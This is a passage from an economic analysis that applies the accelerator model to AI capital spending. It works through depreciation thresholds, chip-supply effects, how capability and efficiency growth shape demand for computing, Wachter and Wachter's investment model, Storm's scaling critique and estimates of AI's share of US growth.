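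| 4 | 25% | 560 | 224 |
| 5 | 15% | 644 | 224 |

Gross investment never falls. If growth had dropped straight from 100% to 15% in year 2, investment would have been 80 instead of 170, 36% less than in year 1. Predicting a downturn therefore requires knowing how quickly growth will fall to 15%, not just that it eventually will.

*The Strategic Factors* (Clark, 1934) describes how demand for a new product usually grows at a roughly constant percentage rate at first and later levels off. Suppose the stock of computing follows a logistic S-curve, doubling every year at first, with the same 25% wear. Gross investment then peaks when the stock reaches about 70% of its final size, and afterwards declines to the replacement level, only about 17% below the peak. If the stock instead suddenly stopped growing after a year of doubling, gross investment would fall by 60%.

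These calculations compare whole years, and shorter periods give different results. Mises Daily's *The Accelerator and Say's Law* (1956), a critique from the free-market Austrian school, rightly objected that accelerator examples choose their time periods arbitrarily. Suppose a stock that has been doubling every year suddenly slows to an annual growth rate of 60%. Spending over the next four quarters will be about 36% higher than over the previous four. But in the first of those quarters it will be 11% lower than in the quarter before, and it will not return to its old level until the second. Spending will dip in this way if growth drops to any annual rate below 74%. One weak quarter of orders is therefore much weaker evidence of a downturn than a weak year.

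### The age of the equipment

The calculation so far assumes that the same share of the stock wears out every year, whatever its age. That is unrealistic if most of the machines are new. Suppose every machine lasts exactly four years, and companies bought 1, 2, 4 and 8 machines in the last four years. They now own 15, twice as many as a year ago. This year only the one machine from the first year wears out. If they buy 8 again, they replace it and add 7, so the stock grows by 47%. Investment therefore falls if the stock grows by less than 47%. The threshold was 37.5% before, and it is higher here because fewer machines need replacing when most of the stock is new.

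Clark's thresholds of 3.717% and 8.1% come from the same method. For a stock that has grown at a steady rate g, with machines that last L years, the threshold is

g × [(1 + g)^−1 − (1 + g)^−L] / [1 − (1 + g)^−L]

If servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes for its own, the threshold after steady doubling is 49%. At slower growth, the two methods give nearly the same threshold. With 10% growth, it is 7.1% if equipment lasts four years and 6.8% if a quarter of the stock wears out each year.

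A young stock also makes purchases fall further when growth stops completely. If the companies in the example want no growth at all, their purchases drop from 8 machines to 1, or by 88% instead of 60%. Purchases then recover through replacement alone, because to keep 15 machines the companies have to buy 1, 2, 4 and 8 again over the next four years. The pattern repeats as long as every machine lasts exactly four years. According to Chipman, Frisch studied such replacement waves in 1927 and found that they normally die out when equipment has a wide mix of lifetimes. Chips, power equipment and buildings have very different lifetimes, but chips and servers make up most of the spending, and companies bought a large part of them within two years, so some replacement will probably bunch around 2030.

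Owners can also choose when to scrap a machine. Clark used American cars as his example. Production dropped nearly 75%, from 5.6 million in 1929 to 1.4 million in 1932, while the number of registered cars fell by just over 9%. People kept their old cars longer. In 1928, Americans scrapped about 960,000 more cars than the industry had built for them seven years earlier, and in 1932 they scrapped about 940,000 fewer.

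To allow for this, use one rate of wear for last year and another for this year:

threshold = (g + d last year)/(1 + g) − d this year

After a doubling of the stock, with 25% wear last year, the threshold is 62.5% minus this year's rate of wear. If wear stays at 25%, the threshold is 37.5%. If companies postpone scrapping and retire only 15% of their machines, the threshold rises to 47.5%. If better chips make old ones not worth the electricity to run and companies retire 35%, the threshold falls to 27.5%. Faster progress in chips can therefore keep investment up even when demand for computing slows.

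### Shortages and spare machines

The formula also assumes that companies owned as many machines as they wanted last year. Suppose they wanted to go from 100 to 200, but suppliers could deliver only enough to reach 180. If 25% of machines wear out each year, they had 75 left and bought 105. This year they want 260, which is 30% more than last year's target of 200. They have 135 left after wear, so they order 125. That is 19% more than they bought last year, even though growth of 30% is below the threshold. Without the shortage, purchases would have fallen by 12%.

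Spare capacity has the opposite effect. If the companies had ended last year with 220 machines instead of the 200 they wanted, orders would have fallen by 34%. Critics of the accelerator have long stressed how common idle equipment is. Mises Daily cites a New York newspaper plant that used its presses only 11% of the time and an aircraft manufacturer that used its gear-cutting equipment 16% of the time. Companies like these could meet much more demand without buying more equipment.

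In the autumn of 2026 Microsoft was still short of computing capacity, so a modest slowdown might at first only reduce the backlog of unmet demand. That backlog protects investment only until supply catches up. The first year without a shortage is dangerous for investment because the extra orders placed to close the shortage also stop.

### Dollars and machines

Armstrong notes that nearly all writers on the accelerator measured output and equipment in real terms, because price changes obscure the relationship between the two. But company accounts and forecasts of capital spending are in dollars.

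Suppose each machine in the first example cost $1,000 last year and costs $700 this year. Last year's 125 machines cost $125,000, and the same money now buys about 179. After replacing 50, the companies can add 129 to their stock of 200, which is growth of 64%. If the stock grows more slowly than that, dollar spending falls. For a price change of p, which is −0.3 here, the formula becomes

threshold = (g + d)/[(1 + g)(1 + p)] − d

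If machines also last exactly four years, the threshold is about 70%.

The price in this formula has to be the price of a given amount of computing, not of a chip. If a new chip costs 40% more than the old one and does twice the work, the price of computing has fallen by 30%.

When prices fall this fast, spending can drop even if the stock's growth doesn't slow. With prices falling 30% a year, the stock has to grow by about 43% a year to hold dollar spending level. If it grows at a steady 40%, spending declines by 2% a year. This decline isn't an accelerator effect, since growth hasn't slowed.

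When prices rise, companies can spend more while buying fewer machines. If computing became 20% more expensive after a doubling, spending would fall only if growth dropped below 27%. At 30% growth, companies would buy 12% fewer machines but spend about 6% more. This could happen with AI servers, which became more expensive in 2026.

Mixing dollars with physical capacity is the other common mistake. An analyst might learn that the world's computing capacity will grow by 50%, compare this with the threshold of 37.5%, and conclude that spending will rise. Physical purchases would rise by 20%, but with prices falling 30%, spending would fall by 16%. Balance sheets cause a similar error because they record equipment at its original cost. After two years of 30% price falls, computing capacity bought for $100 costs $49 to replace.

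In the formula, g is the growth of the stock, which is easy to confuse with the growth of spending. If a company with 100 machines raises its purchases from 30 to 60 at constant prices, its spending doubles, but if 25 machines wear out, its stock grows by only 35%. Its threshold is 19%, rather than the 37.5% it would get by using the 100% growth in spending as g. The doubling of AI capital spending in 2026 therefore can't be used as g, and calculating the threshold for AI equipment requires an estimate of its stock.

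### One stage up the supply chain

Chip makers' desired capital stock of factories and tools depends on how many chips they expect to sell. Armstrong argued that for individual industries, the accelerator should link each stage of production to the one before it, as with pig iron and the blast furnaces that produce it. The calculation can therefore be repeated for chip-making capacity, with chip purchases in place of final demand.

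Suppose chip purchases grew by 80% last year and grow by 30% this year, and 10% of chip-making capacity wears out each year. If the industry started with capacity for 100 chips, it needed capacity for 180 last year and needs capacity for 234 this year. Last year it bought capacity for 90 chips, 80 to expand and 10 to replace what wore out. This year it buys capacity for 72, 54 to expand and 18 to replace. At constant prices, spending on capacity falls by 20% even though chip purchases rise by 30%. The threshold for this stage is 40%, meaning that spending on capacity falls if chip purchases grow by less than that this year.

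Growth in chip purchases depends on how fast the stock of computing is growing. In the next table, that stock has been growing by 80% a year for some time, and chip purchases and chip-making capacity have grown at the same rate. Growth in the stock then changes to the rate in the first column. Throughout, 25% of the stock wears out each year and prices are constant.

| Growth of the computing stock | Change in chip purchases | Change in spending on chip-making capacity |
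|---|---|---|
| 80% | +80% | +80% |
| 60% | +46% | +11% |
| 50% | +29% | −23% |
| 40% | +11% | −57% |
| 30% | −6% | −91% |

Chip purchases fall only if growth in the computing stock drops below 33%, but spending on chip-making capacity falls once that growth drops below 57%. A slowdown that cloud companies and their customers hardly notice can therefore cause a severe slump for the makers of chip-making tools, and a drop in tool orders does not prove that companies are buying fewer AI chips.

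The falls in the last column are probably too large, because the calculation assumes that chip makers match their capacity to demand within a year and use it only for AI. Mises Daily objected to such rigid specialization in accelerator examples, citing a machine-tool maker that had branched out into construction and textile equipment. Some chip-making tools can likewise make chips for phones and cars. If those industries were expanding and short of chips, they could take over part of the capacity planned for AI, but their own orders for tools would then shrink.

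## Estimating how capability growth changes the demand for computing

The threshold growth rate applies to the stock of computing that companies want to own, but researchers mostly publish measures of what the best AI models can do. A model that handles tasks ten times as long could need far more than ten times as many chips if customers find many new uses for it, or fewer if it also runs on less hardware. Applying the accelerator to AI therefore requires an estimate of how capability growth changes the amount of computing companies want.

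### Splitting the growth of computing demand

The simplest connection splits the growth of desired computing into three parts:

growth in desired computing = growth in use × growth in computing per task ÷ efficiency gain

Each part is a yearly multiple, so 2 means a doubling. Use is the number of tasks people give to AI. Computing per task is the amount the average task would need with last year's methods, and it rises when people set longer problems or let models reason for longer. The efficiency gain is how much less computing the same task needs because software and models have improved.

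Suppose use triples, computing per task doubles and efficiency triples. Desired computing then grows by a factor of 3 × 2 ÷ 3, so it doubles. Suppose instead that capability growth slows, fewer new kinds of work become possible, and use grows by only 50%. The next table shows what might follow. Its last column assumes that the stock of computing also doubled last year, that a quarter of it wears out each year and that prices are constant.

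| | Use | Computing per task | Efficiency | Desired computing | Change in purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | ×3 | ×2 | ×3 | ×2 | +100% |
| Only use slows | ×1.5 | ×2 | ×3 | ×1 | −60% |
| Efficiency slows too | ×1.5 | ×2 | ×1.5 | ×2 | +100% |
| All three slow | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | ×1.5 | +20% |

The same slowdown in use can cut purchases by 60% or leave them doubling, depending on how fast efficiency improves. Efficiency gains are likely to slow along with capability gains because much of the same research produces both. A better training method can make a large model more capable, or let a small model match last year's large one. If researchers run out of such methods, customers get fewer new abilities, but they also need more hardware for the old ones than they would if efficiency had kept improving. The danger for chip sales is that engineers could keep cutting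 the cost of existing models after capability stops improving.

Slower capability growth could either reduce or increase the computing used per task. Longer tasks need more computing, so computing per task should grow more slowly if task length does. But if a model often fails, users may run it several times and keep the best answer, which takes more computing.

Analysts can easily count better chips twice, in both the price term of the threshold formula and the efficiency gain. If the stock is measured in units of computing, a chip that does twice the work for the same money changes only the price term. If the stock is measured in number of chips, it changes the efficiency gain instead.

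### Cheaper computing creates use

The three parts also affect one another. When efficiency triples and developers pass the savings on, a task costs a third as much, and customers will buy more of them. Let η (eta) be the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%, and let A be the growth in use at unchanged prices. For a multiple c in computing per task and e in efficiency,

growth in desired computing = A × c × e^(η − 1)

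If η is 1, efficiency cancels out, because customers spend the whole saving on more tasks. With A × c = 2, the growth in desired computing is:

| Response of use to price (η) | Efficiency triples | Efficiency grows by half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +15% | +63% |
| 1 | +100% | +100% |
| 1.5 | +246% | +145% |

Slower efficiency gains support the demand for computing only if η is below 1. If η is above 1, they reduce it, and a general slowdown in AI research would then lower chip sales through both slower capability growth and slower efficiency gains. η probably differs between customers. A firm that summarises its 10,000 contracts won't do it ten times because the price fell, while a programmer with a cheap coding agent may run dozens of them. Forecasters who change the efficiency figure but hold use fixed are assuming, usually without noticing, that η is zero.

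### Training, inference and slow adoption

The split fits inference, where the amount of computing depends on the number of tasks. Training differs because developing a model takes the same computing whether a million or a billion people use it. The amount used for training depends on how large a run developers can afford and what they expect to gain from it.

Suppose companies own 200 units of computing, twice as many as a year ago, and use 80 for training and 120 for inference. They bought 125 units last year, and 50 wear out this year. Capability growth slows, and the amount of computing they want for inference grows by 60% instead of doubling as before. This year's purchases depend on how developers react.

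| Training computing | Total wanted | Growth of the stock | Purchases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows from 80 to 200 | 392 | 96% | 242 | +94% |
| Stays at 80 | 272 | 36% | 122 | −2% |
| Halves to 40 | 232 | 16% | 82 | −34% |

Developers who think a rival is about to overtake them may respond to weak progress with bigger training runs, and spending will keep rising for a while. If they conclude that bigger runs are no longer worth the money, they can use the training machines to serve customers instead, and each machine they switch means one fewer to buy for inference.

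Some spending on inference, like spending on training, depends on research budgets rather than customer orders. *The Epoch Brief* of October 2026 (Stewart, 2026), a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describes soaring spending on coding agents inside OpenAI. Running these agents is inference, but OpenAI's spending on them depends on its research budget.

Use also lags behind capability. Customers have to hear about a new ability, test it, and change the way they work. Wachter and Wachter cite historical research finding that electricity took about 40 years to spread from the power industry to manufacturing and services. AI has spread much faster, but the delay still means that use can keep growing after models stop improving.

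For example, suppose the number of tasks worth giving to AI has been tripling every year, and each year customers start using AI for a third of the remaining ones. Use then also triples every year and stays at three sevenths of the total. If models stop improving when the total is 700 tasks, use rises from 300 to 433, 522 and 581 over the next three years, which is growth of 44%, 21% and 11%. If customers take up only a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 60%, 34% and 23%. A large stock of unused abilities keeps growth positive for years, but growth still drops sharply in the first year, and the accelerator responds to that drop.

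A slowdown has a much milder effect than a halt. If the potential goes from tripling to doubling each year, and customers again take up a third of the remaining tasks, use still grows by 122% in the first year and 107% in the second.

### What the current measures can supply

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

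The growth trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

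The bigger problem in estimating the demand for computing is that customers don't buy benchmark tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's update also included work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI models, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as the tasks AI handled in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October.

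So tenfold growth in time horizons can't serve as the estimate of growth in use. Time horizons are a good early sign of whether capability growth is slowing, and by this measure it isn't. Estimates of growth in use have to come from counts of tasks or of tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure and sell computing. Stewart notes that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, but headcounts are a poor substitute because one person with ten agents generates far more inference than one with a chatbot.

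Epoch AI publishes the most useful figures on efficiency. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

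Putting 13 straight into the formula would be a mistake because it measures a fall in price, and prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when competition squeezes profit margins, or when developers sell at a loss. If the price of computing falls 30% a year, a 13-fold drop in the price of an answer leaves about a 9-fold gain from everything else. If margins also shrank, the efficiency gain was smaller than that.

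The other reason is that the figure holds performance fixed, while customers keep moving to better models, which limits how much efficiency gains reduce their demand for computing. Suppose half of a company's computing goes on routine work that last year's performance is good enough for, and the other half on work for which it always buys the best model. The routine half falls from 50 units to about 6. The demanding half stays at 50 if the new model needs as much computing as the old one. The company's total then falls from 100 units to 56, a 1.8-fold saving instead of a 9-fold one. If models stop improving, the whole 100 could shrink to 11 unless the company finds more work for AI.

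Roodman and Bye's results also suggest how much of this would happen. The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability before competition brings the price down. Without new abilities, all the existing ones would age, and the yearly fall would drift towards 4.7-fold or lower. If the price of computing again falls 30% a year, the remaining efficiency gain would be about 3.3-fold, close to the tripling in the first example. The product of use and computing per task would therefore still have to more than triple every year to keep the desired stock level.

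### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter avoid these measurements altogether. They start from what companies are spending and ask how large an improvement in AI would justify it. Their model has an AI sector with output

Y = z^(1 − α) × K^α

where K is the capital stock, z is productivity and α is a third. Companies add capital until the last dollar is expected to earn its yearly cost. That cost is 40 cents, made up of a required return of 15% and wear of 25%. The desired stock works out as

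K* = z × (αΩ/0.40)^(1/(1 − α))

Ω (omega) accounts for the chance of another breakthrough, and is 1 if companies expect none. Desired capital is therefore proportional to productivity, so if AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment.

In 2022 and 2023 spending was flat, so Wachter and Wachter assume it just replaced what wore out. The 2022 figure of $155 billion, divided by 25%, gives a starting stock of $620 billion. For 2024 to 2027 they add up actual and projected spending by the five big builders, including $1,090 billion for 2027, and get $2,452 billion. Let B be the size of a one-time jump in productivity. If companies adjust at once and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years, their total spending is

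620 × (0.25 + B − 1 + 0.75 × B)

Setting this equal to 2,452 gives a B of about 2.7. The desired stock rises to $1,669 billion.

For 2028 and 2029, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance each year that another jump of the same size will come the following year. Companies that might need much more equipment in 2029 want some of it ready in 2028, so the desired stock rises to $2,966 billion. After wear, $1,252 billion of the old stock is left, so companies have to spend about $1,715 billion in 2028.

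If the breakthrough doesn't come, productivity doesn't change. The chance of one in 2030 is still 50%, so the desired stock stays at $2,966 billion and companies replace only what wears out. Spending falls 57% to $741 billion in 2029. From 2030, the expected chance of a breakthrough falls to about 4% a year, a figure Wachter and Wachter derive from share prices. The desired stock shrinks to $1,763 billion, and replacing a quarter of it costs $441 billion a year.

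This is the accelerator effect in its most severe form. Desired capital stops growing between 2028 and 2029, although nobody becomes less optimistic and no lender withdraws. There is also no multiplier effect, because AI companies' spending doesn't affect their customers' demand.

With a breakthrough in 2029, the same formulas give spending of $5,758 billion that year. Wachter and Wachter put the chance of no further breakthrough in either year at one in four. In that case they still find that AI adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030, so capital spending can fall steeply even if the technology works.

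### Testing the fall in 2029

The peak of $1,715 billion depends on the 50% chance, which Wachter and Wachter chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. At 25%, the same formulas give $1,035 billion in 2028 and $572 billion in 2029, a fall of 45%.

Removing the chance altogether brings the fall forward. Companies would then want no more than the stock they have at the end of 2027. That stock is about $2,160 billion when actual and projected spending are entered year by year. This is more than the $1,669 billion in the model because most of the spending comes late, so the equipment has had little time to wear out. Replacing a quarter of the stock costs $540 billion, half of what the five firms are projected to spend in 2027.

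The model matches the four-year total for spending but gets the timing wrong. It assumes companies adjust at once, in which case they would have spent about $1,200 billion in 2024 and $417 billion in each of the next three years. Their spending actually started at $226 billion and is heading for $1,090 billion. Wachter and Wachter calculate in a presentation of the paper that moving the adjustment to the end of the period raises the jump from 2.7 to between 3.4 and 5.0. They also note that some of the spending may already be preparation for future breakthroughs, which would make the jump smaller.

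Immediate adjustment also gives an odd result in 2030, when spending would have to be negative. When expectations fall, companies have $2,966 billion of equipment and want $1,763 billion. Wear removes $742 billion of the difference, so spending would have to be minus $461 billion. With Hicks's floor of zero on spending, they would buy nothing in 2030, about $95 billion of equipment in 2031 and $441 billion in 2032.

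Wachter and Wachter regard the negative figure as an artefact. They also use a smoother rule from 2029, under which companies close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. Applying this rule in 2028 too gives spending of $850 billion in 2028, $814 billion in 2029 and $389 billion in 2030. Spending still falls steeply, but a year later, when hope is lost rather than when the breakthrough fails to arrive. The timing of a downturn in the model therefore depends mostly on the adjustment rule.

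Slower depreciation makes the fall in spending steeper. In an appendix, Wachter and Wachter try a depreciation rate of 15%, on the grounds that a third of an AI campus is long-lived buildings and power equipment. If the productivity jump is still 2.7, their formulas give spending of about $2,580 billion in 2028 and again $741 billion in 2029, a drop of 71%. Replacement costs hardly change, because the stock is larger but wears out more slowly. The drop is steeper because expansion accounts for much more of the 2028 spending.

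The model's least plausible assumption is that AI improves only in jumps. Productivity doesn't grow between jumps, so the moderate scenario describes a complete halt in progress rather than a slowdown. If productivity and the desired stock grew by about 25% in 2028, companies starting with $2,160 billion of equipment would spend as much as in 2027. The model therefore can't show that slower capability growth alone causes a downturn unless the slowdown is drastic.

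In the model, the AI sector can also sell any amount at a constant price, so every gain in productivity makes companies want more machines. This amounts to assuming that use responds very strongly to price, and it rules out the possibility that efficiency gains leave data centres underused.

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the 2.7 is what managers believe and may not be true. Managers could all be too optimistic, or each could be building for a market share that only one of them can win. The formula gives a jump of 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle when applied to each firm separately. At least some firms are probably wrong about how much equipment they will need. If the real jump is smaller than companies think, they will own too much equipment when they find out, and their spending will fall below the level needed to replace what wears out.

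### From computing back to capability

So far capability has determined the demand for computing. But a cut in spending can also slow capability growth, which would lower the demand for computing further.

The effect works through the stock of computing rather than investment, so it is weaker than it first appears. In the earlier example, the stock doubled to 200 units after purchases of 125. If companies then halve their purchases, the stock still grows by 6%. Developers can also protect research by giving it a larger share of the machines.

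It is disputed how much AI progress would slow if computing grew more slowly. Suppose progress depends on research effort, and effort combines researchers' work, L, and computing, C, as L^(1 − β) × C^β. A high β means that computing is a bottleneck, so extra researchers achieve little without more of it. If work grows fourfold in a year and computing doubles, effort grows 2.8-fold when β is 0.5. If computing grows by only 25% instead, effort still grows 2.2-fold. When β is 0.9, the same slowdown reduces the growth in effort from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold.

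The best recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, summarises its findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR estimates that capability has advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

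Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that research can speed up without more computing, since extra work by AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress. In the formula, this means β can't be close to 1. But Davidson thinks shortages of computing could still slow research later on, and some improvements may only appear when developers train on a larger scale. He doesn't estimate how much a slowdown in computing would slow research. The formula also understates how much AI systems doing research depend on hardware. They run on chips, so a shortage of computing reduces L as well as C.

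Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, gives a more specific reason to expect a link. An early 2026 forecast, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth in task length at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending on computing. Reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total computing only while its share is small. A developer with 100 units of computing who uses 5 for reinforcement learning can raise that to 50 while the total doubles to 200. Another tenfold increase would take 500 units, but a second doubling would bring the total to only 400. Once the share is large, a slowdown in computing growth affects reinforcement learning directly. By November 2026 the predicted slowdown hadn't appeared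 in METR's measurements, which still showed tenfold growth.

The strength of the loop is the product of its two links. Suppose each percentage point taken off computing growth slows capability growth enough to take a quarter of a point off growth in desired computing the following year. The product is then 0.25, and a slowdown of 20 points causes another 5 points, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of about 27. The loop makes the slowdown a third larger, but the slowdown would sustain itself only if the product were 1 or more, and even then adoption delays would spread the effect over several years. With β well below 1 and a large backlog of unused abilities, the product is probably small.

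### Storm's case that scaling must fail

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, expects AI investment to collapse. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) argues that developers can't reach human-level intelligence by adding data and chips, and gives four reasons why the attempt will end badly. Three are that revenue won't cover the cost, companies will have to borrow too much, and suppliers can't build fast enough. The fourth, the only one about capability, is that more computing already brings ever smaller improvements.

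His account of costs starts from the identity R = e × n, where R is the computing that AI requires, e is the performance of each chip and n is the number of chips. He cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that R is growing more than twice as fast as e, so n has to rise. He then argues that cheaper tokens don't help, because each query uses many more of them. The cost per million tokens fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025, from $20 to $0.40, but a typical business query went from fewer than 220 tokens in 2021 to around 22,000 in 2025.

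Tokens per query grew a hundredfold in four years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Storm draws a stronger conclusion than these numbers support. At his prices, 220 tokens cost 0.44 cents and 22,000 cost 0.88 cents, so the cost of a query only doubled while the answers became much better. The increase in tokens also requires 100 times as many calculations, not 200 times as he writes. His extra factor of two comes from the two calculations that each token requires per model parameter, but each token required two before as well.

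His argument even implies that chip sales would rise for a time, because if each improvement takes more computing than the last, developers who keep trying must buy more chips. He expects tokens per query to reach between 150,000 and 1.5 million by 2030. That is growth of 1.5- to 2.3-fold a year, enough to support a large increase in computing if someone pays for it.

Events since December 2025 have gone against his claim that scaling was hitting a wall. He cited an earlier METR study in which programmers took 19% longer with early-2025 AI tools. Time horizons have since grown from about an hour to a day or more, and METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. He also pointed to falling use of AI among large American companies, but near-daily use has since more than doubled, and cloud providers report more demand than they can serve. These measures show no sign of the slowdown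 in capability growth that his fourth reason requires.

Parts of Storm's case hold up. METR's results on judgement and Naam's on everyday research both fit his view that models are less dependable in real work than on tests, although neither shows that they can't improve. His objection about revenue doesn't depend on capability growth stopping. He quotes Bain's estimate that AI companies will need $2 trillion a year by 2030 to pay for the computing they plan, and will probably fall $800 billion short. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the AI sector has to produce a similar amount, about $2.04 trillion a year, against $720 billion before the boom, although the two totals don't cover the same businesses. Storm considers such a sum impossible, while Wachter and Wachter take the investment as evidence that managers expect it. If Storm is right about customers' willingness to pay, spending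 could fall while capability is still growing tenfold a year by METR's measure.

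## Estimating how much AI spending feeds back into AI demand

Some of the money that customers pay for AI comes from AI investment, by two routes. People who earn their living building data centres may spend part of their income on AI. Chip makers and cloud companies also invest in AI developers, who spend the money on computing. The sector model represents both routes with one number, f, the share of investment that comes back as AI demand a year later. No statistical office publishes f, so forecasters have to estimate it from its components.

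### From a $100 cut to AI purchases

Suppose AI companies cut their capital spending in the US by $100. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) uses a rule of thumb that the building accounts for a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and IT equipment for the rest. By that rule, builders lose $25 and equipment suppliers lose $75.

Much of the equipment comes from abroad. Factories in Asia make the processors that Nvidia designs in the US, and most of the imported servers come from Mexico and Vietnam. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that US imports of computers and parts equaled more than half of all investment in information-processing equipment. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, guesses that the share is a third or more in *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*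 The share is probably higher than either figure for AI servers alone. If it is two thirds, foreign suppliers lose $50 of the $100 and Americans lose the rest.

With a multiplier of two, the first loss of $50 grows to $100 as the people affected spend less. The next step is to estimate the share of income spent on AI. Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in its latest quarter. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, or about 0.2% of US GDP, and many of Anthropic's customers are abroad, so 1% is a reasonable guess for all AI services. The right-hand column uses values chosen to make the loop as strong as is defensible.

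| | Likely values | Generous values |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in AI capital spending | $100 | $100 |
| Part that falls on imports | $50 | $0 |
| First loss of income | $50 | $100 |
| Total loss of income, with a multiplier of two | $100 | $200 |
| Share of income spent on AI | 1% | 3% |
| Loss of AI purchases | $1 | $6 |

So f is about 0.01, or at most 0.06. If the capital-output ratio v is again 3, fv is about 0.03, or at most 0.18, far below the 1 needed for lasting swings. A $100 cut in investment leads to a further cut of about $3 the next year, or $18 with the higher value of f.

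This loop is weak because people everywhere spend so little of an extra dollar on AI. Imports matter less than they seem to, since American companies sell AI all over the world, and the $50 that doesn't reach Americans is income for somebody in Taiwan or Mexico, who may also pay for a chatbot. Imports do determine which economies suffer when AI investment falls. Capital Economics, a research firm, thinks that a retreat in AI investment would slow US growth without causing a recession if demand for AI services holds up, and that suppliers such as Taiwan and Korea would be hurt more (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026).

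Even the $100 loss of income is probably too high for the US, because AI investment competes with other spending. The economist Dean Baker notes in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Home building shrank at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. If data-centre work dried up, some electricians would move to home building, which would offset part of the lost income.

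### AI's part in American growth

Estimates of how much AI adds to US growth range from a few tenths of a percentage point to nearly all of it. The best-known estimate is by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Furman found that all investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without it, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%.

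This is arithmetic on national accounts categories, and Furman didn't present it as an estimate of what would have happened without AI. He thought that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what the boom added. His categories also include ordinary office computers and software, and he did not subtract imports.

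Carpinelli and colleagues did subtract them, which reduced the contribution of technology investment in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. In the next two quarters it was 0.6 and 0.2 points. They put the average at around 20% of growth, though their rounded quarterly figures give closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed more than technology investment in all three quarters.

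Other methods give similar numbers. Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) counted only data centres and chip factories. They estimated spending on data-centre equipment at three times the cost of construction, and got an average of 0.4 points a year for the three years after 2022. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports that Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics attributes 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors. Bivens used a broad group of categories, including research and power plants, but counted only the amount above their normal contribution. The group added 0.4 points in an average year from 2007 to 2019 and 0.76 in the first half of 2025, so he credits AI with about 0.35.

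The agreement between 0.3 and 0.4 is partly luck. The BIS figure includes imported equipment, a caveat given in a footnote, and so does Bivens's. Both would be lower if imports were subtracted. Carpinelli and colleagues subtract imports but count all technology investment as if none of it would have happened without AI.

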